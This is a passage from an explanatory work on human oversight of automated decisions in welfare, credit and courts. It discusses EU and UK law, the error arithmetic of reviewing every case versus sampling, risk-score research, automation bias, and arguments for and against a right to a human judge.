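If a company sends a bank a credit score and a bank employee then refuses the loan, the company can claim that it decided nothing, and the bank can claim that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret.

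The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank counted as making a decision, because customers would have to ask the bank for an explanation and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

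This reasoning could apply to the outcome predictor that led to Pell losing her lawyer, even though the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't. If a European legal aid office turned away everyone whose chance of winning a vendor's software put below one in four, the vendor's forecast might count as the decision. A court would still have to accept that losing free legal help affects someone as significantly as a legal decision would.

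The ruling didn't specify how much reliance is "strong", and agreement rates alone can't show how much lawyers rely on a forecast. If their decisions match the forecast in 95 of 100 cases, the office's lawyers may be deferring to it, or they may have reached the same view independently. To find out, someone would have to compare their decisions with and without the forecast. An office that has lawyers record a view before they see the forecast would have much better evidence that its decisions are its own.

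#### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations that specify which cases do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement.

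The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its guidance on AI that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. It said they need real influence over the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. A caseworker who can see only what the program displays will have trouble meeting this standard.

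The UK test resembles the EU's, but failing it has milder consequences. In the EU, a significant decision without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, most such decisions are now lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claimant like George Eldridge would have more protection from automation than Pell, whose allowance depends only on her income.

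### When does reviewing every case help?

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions to cut benefits, and 500 of them are wrong. Caseworkers review every file and fix 40 percent of the wrong decisions, which leaves 300. They also wrongly reverse 3 percent of the 9,500 right decisions, which creates 285 new errors. The agency ends up with 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than without review.

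These rates are invented, but the result follows from a simple condition. Let e be the software's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate (the share of wrong decisions they fix) and f their false-reversal rate (the share of right decisions they reverse). For every decision reviewed, review removes c × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). It reduces errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285, so review does harm. If reviewers caught the same share of errors, they would have to wrongly reverse fewer than about 2.1 percent of correct decisions for review to help.

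The condition also means that review reduces errors only if the software's error rate is higher than f / (c + f), or about 7 percent with these reviewers. If the software got 15 percent of the cuts wrong, review would lower the number of errors from 1,500 to 1,155. If it got only 1 percent wrong, review would raise the number from 100 to 357. The same caseworkers can therefore reduce errors when an agency first installs a poor system and add errors after the system improves.

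Counting all errors equally may be unfair to the reviewers. Fixing a wrongful cut restores money someone needs to live on, while reversing a correct cut means the agency pays someone who doesn't qualify. The review in the example prevents 200 wrongful cuts but causes 285 undeserved payments, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful cut does at least 1.43 times as much harm as an undeserved payment. That seems very likely for people on low incomes, though the agency must also count the reviewers' salaries. The argument doesn't work when a mistaken reversal also hurts an individual, as when a judge overturns a correct decision to release a defendant before trial.

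#### Checking a sample instead

A monitor might check a random 2 percent of the decisions, or 200 files, about ten of which will contain errors. Even if she corrects all ten without introducing new errors, 490 wrong decisions remain, so correcting only the files she draws is hardly worth her time.

But suppose 300 of the 500 errors come from one fault, such as averaging yearly earnings. About six of these will be in her sample. If she recognises the common cause and the agency corrects every affected case, this fixes all 300 errors, along with about four unrelated ones in her sample.

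| Arrangement | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|
| No review | 500 |
| Caseworkers review every file | 585 |
| Appeals only, if one in ten wrongly treated people appeals and 60 percent of them win | 470 |
| Monitor corrects only the errors in a 2 percent sample | 490 |
| Monitor's findings lead to repair of every case with the shared fault | About 196 |

Sampling also lets the monitor spend 50 times as long on each file as staff who review all 10,000 in the same total hours. She has time to telephone an employer or ask for payslips.

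Sampling often misses rare faults. A 2 percent sample will almost certainly catch a fault that affects 300 files, but it will miss one that affects 20 files about two times in three. If those 20 files all belong to deaf people, or to people with the same unusual pension, the agency needs a separate check on such groups. The monitor also needs someone senior who will act on her findings.

### Which form suits which decision?

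A person should be in the loop when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when deciding well requires something the software lacks. Prison sentences, asylum claims and the removal of a child from a family are clear examples. These decisions often depend on whom to believe or on a standard such as "good cause", and a human decider can hear the person and ask questions. A reviewer who sees the same data as the software and has less time to consider it is much less likely to add anything.

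A person on the loop is enough for large numbers of routine decisions that follow clear rules and are easy to undo. Simple tax assessments and payment orders can qualify if people can object cheaply and nothing irreversible happens before they do. An agency can also use both forms for the same kind of case. Software could grant every benefit claim that plainly qualifies, while a caseworker decides whether to refuse the others. This would put more effort into preventing wrongful refusals than wrongful grants, which is usually the right priority.

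Both arrangements need someone in command. The caseworker who approves Pell's debt can't change the averaging rule, and neither can the official who watches the totals unless a manager gives her that power. According to the 2019 policy paper, the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs, other things being equal. An agency that saves money by taking caseworkers out of the loop should therefore spend some of the savings on testing.

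A signature alone doesn't provide either kind of oversight. Pell's debt notice can't go out until the caseworker signs it, but she isn't really in the loop, because she doesn't have the weekly pay records she would need to reach a different result. She isn't on the loop either, because she sees one file at a time, can't tell that thousands of others have the same fault, and couldn't stop the system if she noticed.

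## Does human review correct a machine's errors?

Joan Pell's caseworker can't correct her debt because the screen doesn't show her weekly pay. A judge who receives a risk score is much better placed to correct an error, because the judge has the file, can question the defendant and can ignore the score. Risk scores therefore test human review under fairly good conditions. Judges often reject the scores, but in the best trial so far they decided no more accurately with a score than without one. Law students who checked debt cases did improve when software showed them which lines of the file to read.

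### How risk scores work

Most risk tools are older and simpler than the word "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, found only one machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The makers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) appear to have estimated how strongly each of its nine factors predicts misconduct, then rounded the weights to whole numbers so that court staff could add up the points. Northpointe, now called Equivant, publishes little about its COMPAS tool, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

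The PSA produces a six-level score for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula combines these with the area's resources and tolerance for risk to produce a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. A recommendation can therefore be harsh even when the score is accurate, because the area's policy is cautious.

Researchers usually measure these tools by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2021 survey of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

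A tool with an AUC of about 0.70 is useful for sorting a large group but leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. It might flag 65 percent of the people who will reoffend and 35 percent of those who won't. If 200 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, it flags 130 of them, along with 280 of the other 800. Of the flagged people, 32 percent reoffend, compared with 12 percent of the rest. A judge who jailed everyone with a flag would jail about two people unnecessarily for each one who would have reoffended.

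The AUC also doesn't measure how well a tool is calibrated, and few studies check this. Most studies count new arrests or convictions as reoffending, although many crimes never lead to either. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a tool that predicts those arrests will look accurate. Missed court dates are a better test because courts record them directly.

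### Why one score can't be fair in every sense

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in one Florida county, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true because ProPublica and Northpointe measured different things.

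A small example shows why. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A will reoffend, but only 20 in group B. A tool flags some people in each group as high-risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but won't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
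| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag. The difference follows from the arithmetic:

false-positive rate = share of reoffenders flagged × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend (the base rate) and v is the share of flagged people who do. If the other two terms are equal across groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. The designers could equalise those rates at 10 percent by reducing group A's false positives from 20 to 5. But if the tool still flagged 30 reoffenders in group A, 86 percent of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in group B, so a judge would have to interpret the same flag differently for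 each group.

Only a perfect tool or equal base rates would remove the conflict between fairness measures. A judge reviewing one case at a time can't remove it, because the unfairness appears only across many cases. Legislatures or courts have to choose which measure matters most. The false-positive rate seems especially important when a flag can lead to jail, because people who are wrongly flagged can lose their liberty. Base rates taken from arrest records may partly reflect unequal policing.

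The 2021 survey mentioned above found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups in most of 11 studies, while three found them less accurate for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that these studies mainly checked whether a score meant the same thing for each group. Comparing false-positive rates might have shown a larger disparity.

### Judges against formulas

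To compare a judge with a formula, a researcher needs to know what each defendant would do after release. Courts learn this only about the people they release. This is called the selective-labels problem. Suppose ten defendants have the same score. The judge releases six who came to court with a relative willing to drive them to the next hearing, and one of the six misses it. The other four go to jail. Those four might have missed court at a different rate if released, because the judge knew about the relatives and the score didn't include that information.

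A judge may also jail someone for reasons other than risk, especially at sentencing, where punishment and deterrence count. A formula that only predicts reoffending can then appear to outperform a judge who was pursuing those other aims.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known attempt to solve both problems. They used bail cases in which the law allowed judges to consider only the defendant's risk. Courts had assigned cases to strict and lenient judges at random, so the people released by lenient judges provided evidence about similar people jailed by strict ones. The researchers then trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

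In simulations, following the model's ranking could have reduced crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the highest-risk defendants.

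Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found the opposite in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which studied the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge there chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases people on a promise to return. Always following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more mistakes about who would miss court or commit a violent crime than the judge made. Most of the extra mistakes would have been needless cash bail, which would have been especially common for non-white defendants.

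The two results conflict less than they appear to. Kleinberg and colleagues built a new model from detailed court data and set its cutoff to match either the judges' jailing rate or the crime rate under the judges' decisions. The PSA adds up points for nine factors. In Dane County, it recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25 percent. Following a formula that recommends bail more often will usually impose it needlessly on more people, even if the formula ranks their risk well. Violent crime was recorded in only 5 percent of cases, so most people given bail under a stricter rule would not have committed a violent crime.

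The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against following that recommendation automatically, but it doesn't show that judges in general are better than formulas at ranking risk. Kleinberg and colleagues' result is also only a simulation. In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions in those cases improved the results, but whether replacing every decision would help depended on the weight given to each kind of error.

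In Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis, whether the judge clearly did better than the PSA depended on how bad needless bail was considered relative to the harm it might prevent. For missed court dates, the judge did better if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing by someone released without it. For violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below these thresholds, the data didn't clearly favour either. They also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found it harsher than the judge too, though a newer model might behave differently.

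### What happens when judges see the score

The Dane County data come from a randomised trial whose published interim results cover 1,891 cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper by Kosuke Imai and other members of the same team, called it the first real-world trial of its kind, to their knowledge. The judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases, and defendants didn't know whether theirs was one of them.

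Random assignment avoids much of the selective-labels problem because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well after release. That number, N per 1,000, is unknown. But if the judge releases 580 of these people without the score and 600 with it, needless bail falls from N − 580 to N − 600, a drop of 20 per 1,000 whatever the value of N.

In the real trial, the PSA score made no significant difference to how often the judge erred, either by setting bail needlessly or by releasing people who then misbehaved. This held for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants.

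The score still influenced the judge's decisions. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent when the recommendation was shown. Where the PSA recommended release, showing the judge the recommendation lowered the use of cash bail from 15 to 11 percent. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall bail rate hardly changed.

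Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation raised agreement with it from 69.9 to 75.5 percent of cases, or about one more decision in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore overstate the PSA's influence when they report that judges in the trial followed it 70 percent of the time, since the judge's decisions matched it about that often when the judge couldn't see it. The 75.5 percent alone might have suggested that the judge relied heavily on the score.

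Results from one county can't settle the question, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present these figures to illustrate their method, ahead of the trial's final analysis. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a trial's design may also affect how judges respond. A judge who gets scores in half of the cases may treat them differently from one who gets them in every case. Judges might also learn from the scores and apply what they learned to cases without them, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike.

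Weaker studies suggest some benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis of 22 studies that compared courts with and without risk tools, or the same courts before and after adopting them. The tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, because courts that adopt a tool often change other policies too.

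#### Whose overrides help?

An override is useful if the judge has important information that the tool lacks. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing. The score influenced sentences, but judges often departed from it, and its effect weakened over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges were more lenient than the score indicated towards some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and work, and gave Black defendants longer sentences than it indicated.

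When a judge overrides the tool to be lenient towards a young defendant, the override isn't necessarily an error. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending gives them high risk scores. A judge may know this and still think that a 19-year-old is less to blame, or has more to lose from prison. Always following the tool would probably have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. Virginia's legislature wanted to imprison fewer low-risk people. Race is different, because a judge has no comparable reason to treat Black defendants more harshly.

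Alex Albright studied a Kentucky reform under which risk scores set a recommended default for bail. According to the summary of her results in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), judges were more likely to replace the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, so their discretion widened the racial gap.

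Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used random assignment to compare the overrides of 62 bail judges with the algorithm's own recommendations. A minority of the judges did better than the algorithm. These judges were more likely to detain people whose case reports showed aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave. With so few judges, these patterns only tentatively suggest that a court should care more about what information leads judges to override the tool than about how often they do it.

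### Where does automation bias appear?

Many critics expected judges to defer to risk scores, and older research supported this expectation. People who work with automated systems sometimes miss a problem because the system did not alert them, or follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which both experts and beginners made these errors. Training reduced the tendency but did not eliminate it.

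Police in London believed a live facial-recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were least likely to intervene when the machine's recommendations were least accurate, which is nearly the opposite of what a legislature wants from oversight.

Other experiments have found less deference. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had helped single out families unfairly, so they may have been unusually wary.

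Better evidence that people catch mistakes comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. According to Lee and colleagues, one study found that workers were less likely to follow the score when the system displayed an incorrect estimate, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Another found that the workers' decisions reduced the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children to 9 percent, compared with 20 percent if the algorithm had decided alone.

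Differences in how much reviewers know independently of the machine probably explain much of this variation. A screener in Allegheny hears the caller's account, and a bail judge usually has a view of the defendant that doesn't depend on the score. An officer who receives a face match on the street has only two pictures to compare and a result that appears certain. A caseworker who sees only Pell's yearly income is in a position closer to the officer's than the judge's.

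Reviewers who resist a score are not necessarily reviewing well. For 19,545 applications to a selective American university, Lee and colleagues randomly varied which of two models' scores admissions officers saw. The models were about equally accurate but put over 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between the models, but it may also mean that a better model would have helped the officers little.

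People who do respond may still use the advice badly. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Letting them change its predictions therefore made the results worse. Participants accepted some bad advice and rejected some good advice, so neither automation bias nor stubbornness fully describes the problem.

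### Why draft rulings may be harder to review

A judge who receives a risk score still has to hear the lawyers, decide and give reasons. A language model can produce a complete ruling, with the facts selected and the reasons written, which changes the reviewer's job in several ways.

Rejecting a draft takes more time than rejecting a score. If reading and signing a draft takes 10 minutes and writing a new ruling takes 90, a judge who rejects one draft falls eight cases behind. The draft also determines which facts the judge notices. A judge who checks each sentence against its source could easily miss something that nobody put in the file, such as Pell's weekly pay records.

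No published experiment appears to have measured how often judges catch errors in complete draft rulings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a test of a tool for reviewing debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can give a default judgment when the person sued doesn't respond, and only 6 percent of debt defendants in Los Angeles respond. Court staff spend about four minutes checking each file against more than a dozen legal requirements.

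Errors were common before anyone introduced AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment against the debtor. In 4 percent, a major defect, such as an expired time limit, should have prevented any judgment. In 10 percent, the amount should have been lower, and in 32 percent, the creditor should have corrected the papers first. The court had granted all 92 requests that were sampled without regard to outcome, including six with major defects.

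The researchers' assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, searches a file for evidence on each requirement. It extracts quotations and tables, confirms that they appear in the file, and then writes a recommendation with links to them. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to 10 minutes per case, and randomly chose which students got the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and 25.9 percent faster. The table compares them with the other students and with the software's own recommendations.

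| Requirement | Students alone | Software alone | Students with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

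The software clearly improved the students' work, much more than their review improved its output. Human review added one to three points on six requirements and lost two on the seventh, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the overall gain statistically significant. Students caught most of the software's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it would have avoided. With or without the software, students found only three of the six cases in which the chain of ownership was defective.

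The comparison with unaided students may slightly overstate how much the assistant helps. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which probably hurt the unaided students more because they were slower. But they also had a checklist and more than twice as much time per case as court staff, so the assistant might help more in a real court.

These results are encouraging for software that points to evidence on narrow factual questions. A student can confirm a payment date in seconds by opening the cited page. It's much harder to check whether a draft ruling relies on the more credible witness, or whether it leaves out the losing side's best argument. Courts should be cautious about treating the students' success as evidence that judges can safely approve draft rulings.

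### Green's case against oversight rules

Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty tools seem safe enough to use.

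Green points out that overseeing a machine can be harder than doing the original task. Agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Explanations of its predictions don't reliably help, and in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

The second flaw is that human review can shift blame from the people who make and choose a system to the people who check it. In 2020 it emerged that Detroit police had arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong face match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigation. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. If anyone had asked beforehand whether such a system was safe, the department could have pointed to the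 officers who were supposed to check its matches.

Green finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores at sentencing but upheld the sentence because the score had made no difference. A court has no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so the court should have found out whether they were good enough to do that before allowing them.

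He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm effectively. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

#### Replies to Green

Green's claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too broad, given the later evidence. The law students caught most of the assistant's errors, and Green mentions the Allegheny workers as an exception. He also accepts that better design might improve oversight, though he doubts it could fully solve the problem. In Dane County, letting the PSA decide alone would have led to worse decisions. That is a good reason to keep the judge, but it doesn't justify using the PSA, which didn't measurably help the judge.

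Another reply is that Green shows agencies and companies using human oversight to defend their tools, but doesn't show that they would have abandoned the tools without it. Robodebt went ahead with very little human checking. Oversight rules might sometimes legitimise a bad tool and at other times stop an agency from removing staff from its decisions altogether. Finding out which happens more often would require comparing similar agencies under different rules.

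Green's alternative also has drawbacks. If a court must prove that its staff can oversee a tool before using it, the court keeps its existing process in the meantime, and in Los Angeles that process lets through judgments the court should refuse. Agencies would also write their own justifications, and the public can't evaluate a problem that an agency leaves out. Australia's Cabinet, for example, approved a Robodebt proposal that didn't mention averaging.

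These drawbacks are reasons to allow small, closely monitored trials, but they don't refute Green's main point. An agency shouldn't rely on a reviewer to make a tool safe unless the agency has tested whether the reviewer can do that. Green's argument is most convincing when a tool is too unreliable to use alone and the only proposed safeguard is an official's signature.

### What helps people review better

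One promising change is to have reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the machine's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people used algorithmic advice. But a judge who has to study the whole file first will save much less time by using a draft. A court could limit the rule to decisions that depend on credibility or discretion, and let staff see the output immediately when they check dates and sums.

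Reviewers also need enough time to look at the evidence. Worledge and colleagues' assistants spent an average of 14 minutes on each Los Angeles file, while court staff have four. The researchers didn't test different time limits, so their experiment can't show how much each extra minute helps. Giving reviewers six more minutes for each of 30,000 cases a year would take 3,000 hours, or roughly the work of two full-time lawyers. That seems worthwhile if it prevents even a fraction of the judgments that the court should have refused.

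Reviewers must also have the authority to change the result, which Idaho's hearing officers lacked. The Allegheny workers overrode bad scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily prevent correction. But authority is not enough. Most of the American bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not beat the algorithm when they overrode it. The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, so an agency should give reviewers such facts and tell them which ones the software has already counted.

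Feedback is harder to provide in a court than in an experiment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in a study where they immediately learned whether each answer was right, and considerably worse in studies where they did not. Judges can't learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a court could tell them how often the people they released missed hearings. A benefits agency could show caseworkers which of their decisions a tribunal later reversed, and why.

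Planting errors in a machine's output can give human reviewers feedback when real outcomes are unknown. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans to test screeners. The method suits visual searches because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30 percent when they appeared in one image in a hundred. No one has tested whether planted errors would make judges more alert, but they would at least measure how many errors judges miss.

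Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If a team of caseworkers catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. The agency should also test how often the team wrongly reverses correct decisions.

Publishing override rates would let outsiders see whether reviewers ever disagree with the software, but a single overall rate is easy to misread. In Dane County, the overall rate was about 25 percent, but the judge rejected 48 percent of the cash-bail recommendations and only 11 percent of the release recommendations. Courts should report overrides separately for harsher and more lenient recommendations, and also by race, because a combined rate would not have revealed the pattern in Kentucky.

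## Should everyone have a right to a human judge?

A right to a human judge could mean that a person decides every case from the start, or that software can decide first but anyone who disagrees can have a person hear the whole case again. The first, stricter version is easiest to defend when the state punishes someone or takes away a child, and hardest to defend for a dispute about a late flight.

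### Can software be an independent tribunal?

Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, derives a right to a human judge from existing human rights law. She is the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, and her reports advise governments but don't bind them. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles people to a hearing before a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal", and the UN committee that interprets the treaty allows no exceptions. A judge is independent if nobody can improperly influence the decision, and impartial if free of personal bias and seen that way by a reasonable observer. Satterthwaite concludes that article 14 requires access to a human judge.

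Neither definition mentions humans, so that last step needs a separate argument. Some judges she consulted thought that family cases require human understanding, or that only a human verdict respects a criminal defendant's dignity. Others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. This last argument is the weakest, because claimants need reasons they can check and challenge, and a model might provide them whether or not it "reasons" as a person does.

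Her stronger argument concerns control. In China, she reports, AI tools monitor judges' decisions and encourage judges to conform to the model's output. A government that wants favourable rulings from human judges has to pressure or replace them one by one, and secure tenure helps them resist. A ministry that controlled a court's model could change thousands of rulings with one update. This is a good reason not to let ministries or vendors control such models, but it doesn't rule out all machine judges, because a court could own its model, fix the version and publish every change.

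Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, argued in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) that a machine can only imitate independence, because its answers always depend on its programming and training. He admits that upbringing and education shape people too, but thinks the words "independent and impartial", which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses, already allow for such differences between humans. He thinks an AI probably can't meet that standard, though he says he can see both sides.

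Satterthwaite's phrase "access to a human judge" could also allow some automation. She mentions without objection that some countries use or are considering judge-supervised automated decisions for high-volume disputes such as air passengers' complaints. But she insists that people with small claims should not have to give up human adjudication, because a small sum can matter a great deal to the person claiming it.

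### A judge who could be in your place

A second argument would apply even if software decided every case correctly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be accused of theft and face a similar jury. That possibility should make the juror more careful, and it makes the verdict a decision by fellow citizens who live under the same law. Software can't go to prison or lose its income, and they write that courts won't be ready for software judges until software can also be a defendant.

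Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. A program could shorten sentences whenever a defendant is old or ill. On their view, this would presumably be a lenient rule rather than mercy, because nobody who could have been in the defendant's place has chosen to spare him.

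One reply is that role reversal matters for its effects, such as care and restraint by those in power, and that a legislature might secure these in other ways if machines were the judges. For example, it could require the same software to decide cases against ministers and the company that built it. This would give powerful people a reason to care how well the software works, though it wouldn't produce mercy as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez understand it.

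Role reversal is also rather theoretical for many human judges. A well-paid judge could end up claiming Pell's allowance, but probably never will. The argument works best for juries, the context in which it was developed, and for criminal punishment, where a verdict also expresses a community's blame. It gives much less reason to require a human judge in a case about an unpaid phone bill.

A judge who is free to show mercy is also free to play favourites. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment responded to a defendant's character when it should have made no difference. A legal system that values mercy has to accept some of this inconsistency, or limit mercy to stages where others can watch for favouritism, such as sentencing in open court.

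### Judge the decision, not the decider

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes judging software by the opinions it writes. If a program regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions and is secure against hacking and similar attacks, Volokh argues, we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment lies behind its opinions. People already rely on many experts whose thinking they can't inspect, and litigants most need a sound decision with convincing reasons.

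This test has the advantage that machines could fail it. It also avoids a double standard, since nobody can directly observe a human judge's reasoning either. But a contest between opinions mostly measures how well they persuade readers. An elegant opinion explaining why Pell owed $2,600 could beat a clumsy one that included the fact that she had earned nothing in the 26 weeks. The competition would need examiners who know the whole file, and some files designed to catch such mistakes. Volokh's security condition is also harder to meet than it sounds, because a party that can rehearse on the court's model could find out which arguments work without hacking it.

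Solove and Matsumi (2024) reject the idea that human failings justify handing decisions to machines. They argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that this changes the decision itself. If Pell's appeal was late because she was in hospital, a program might record "hospital: yes" and "days late: 1" but not whether she was too ill to ask anyone for help. This is a serious problem for systems that use fixed fields. A language model can take in more of her story by reading her letter, but somebody still has to ask her the right question.

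#### A right to a well-calibrated machine

*A Right to a Human Decision*, an article by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, examines possible grounds for the right: human decisions might be more accurate across the population, people might need a human in order to take part and receive reasons, and machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned, too general, or harmful to third parties. Huq concludes that none of these grounds justifies a general right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he wants people to insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

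Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He intends it to address unfair procedure, invasions of privacy and discrimination, as well as the accuracy of a tool's percentages. In an essay for Psyche, he argues that courts should review how a tool performs overall and whether it could be improved, because individual appeals can make matters worse. His example is wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved.

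For example, suppose a program grades 1,000 students and marks 50 of them too low. Ten of the 50 appeal, and eight get their marks corrected. Another 100 students appeal against low marks that were correct, and a human examiner wrongly raises 20 of them. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 62, and most of the new errors favour families who know how to appeal.

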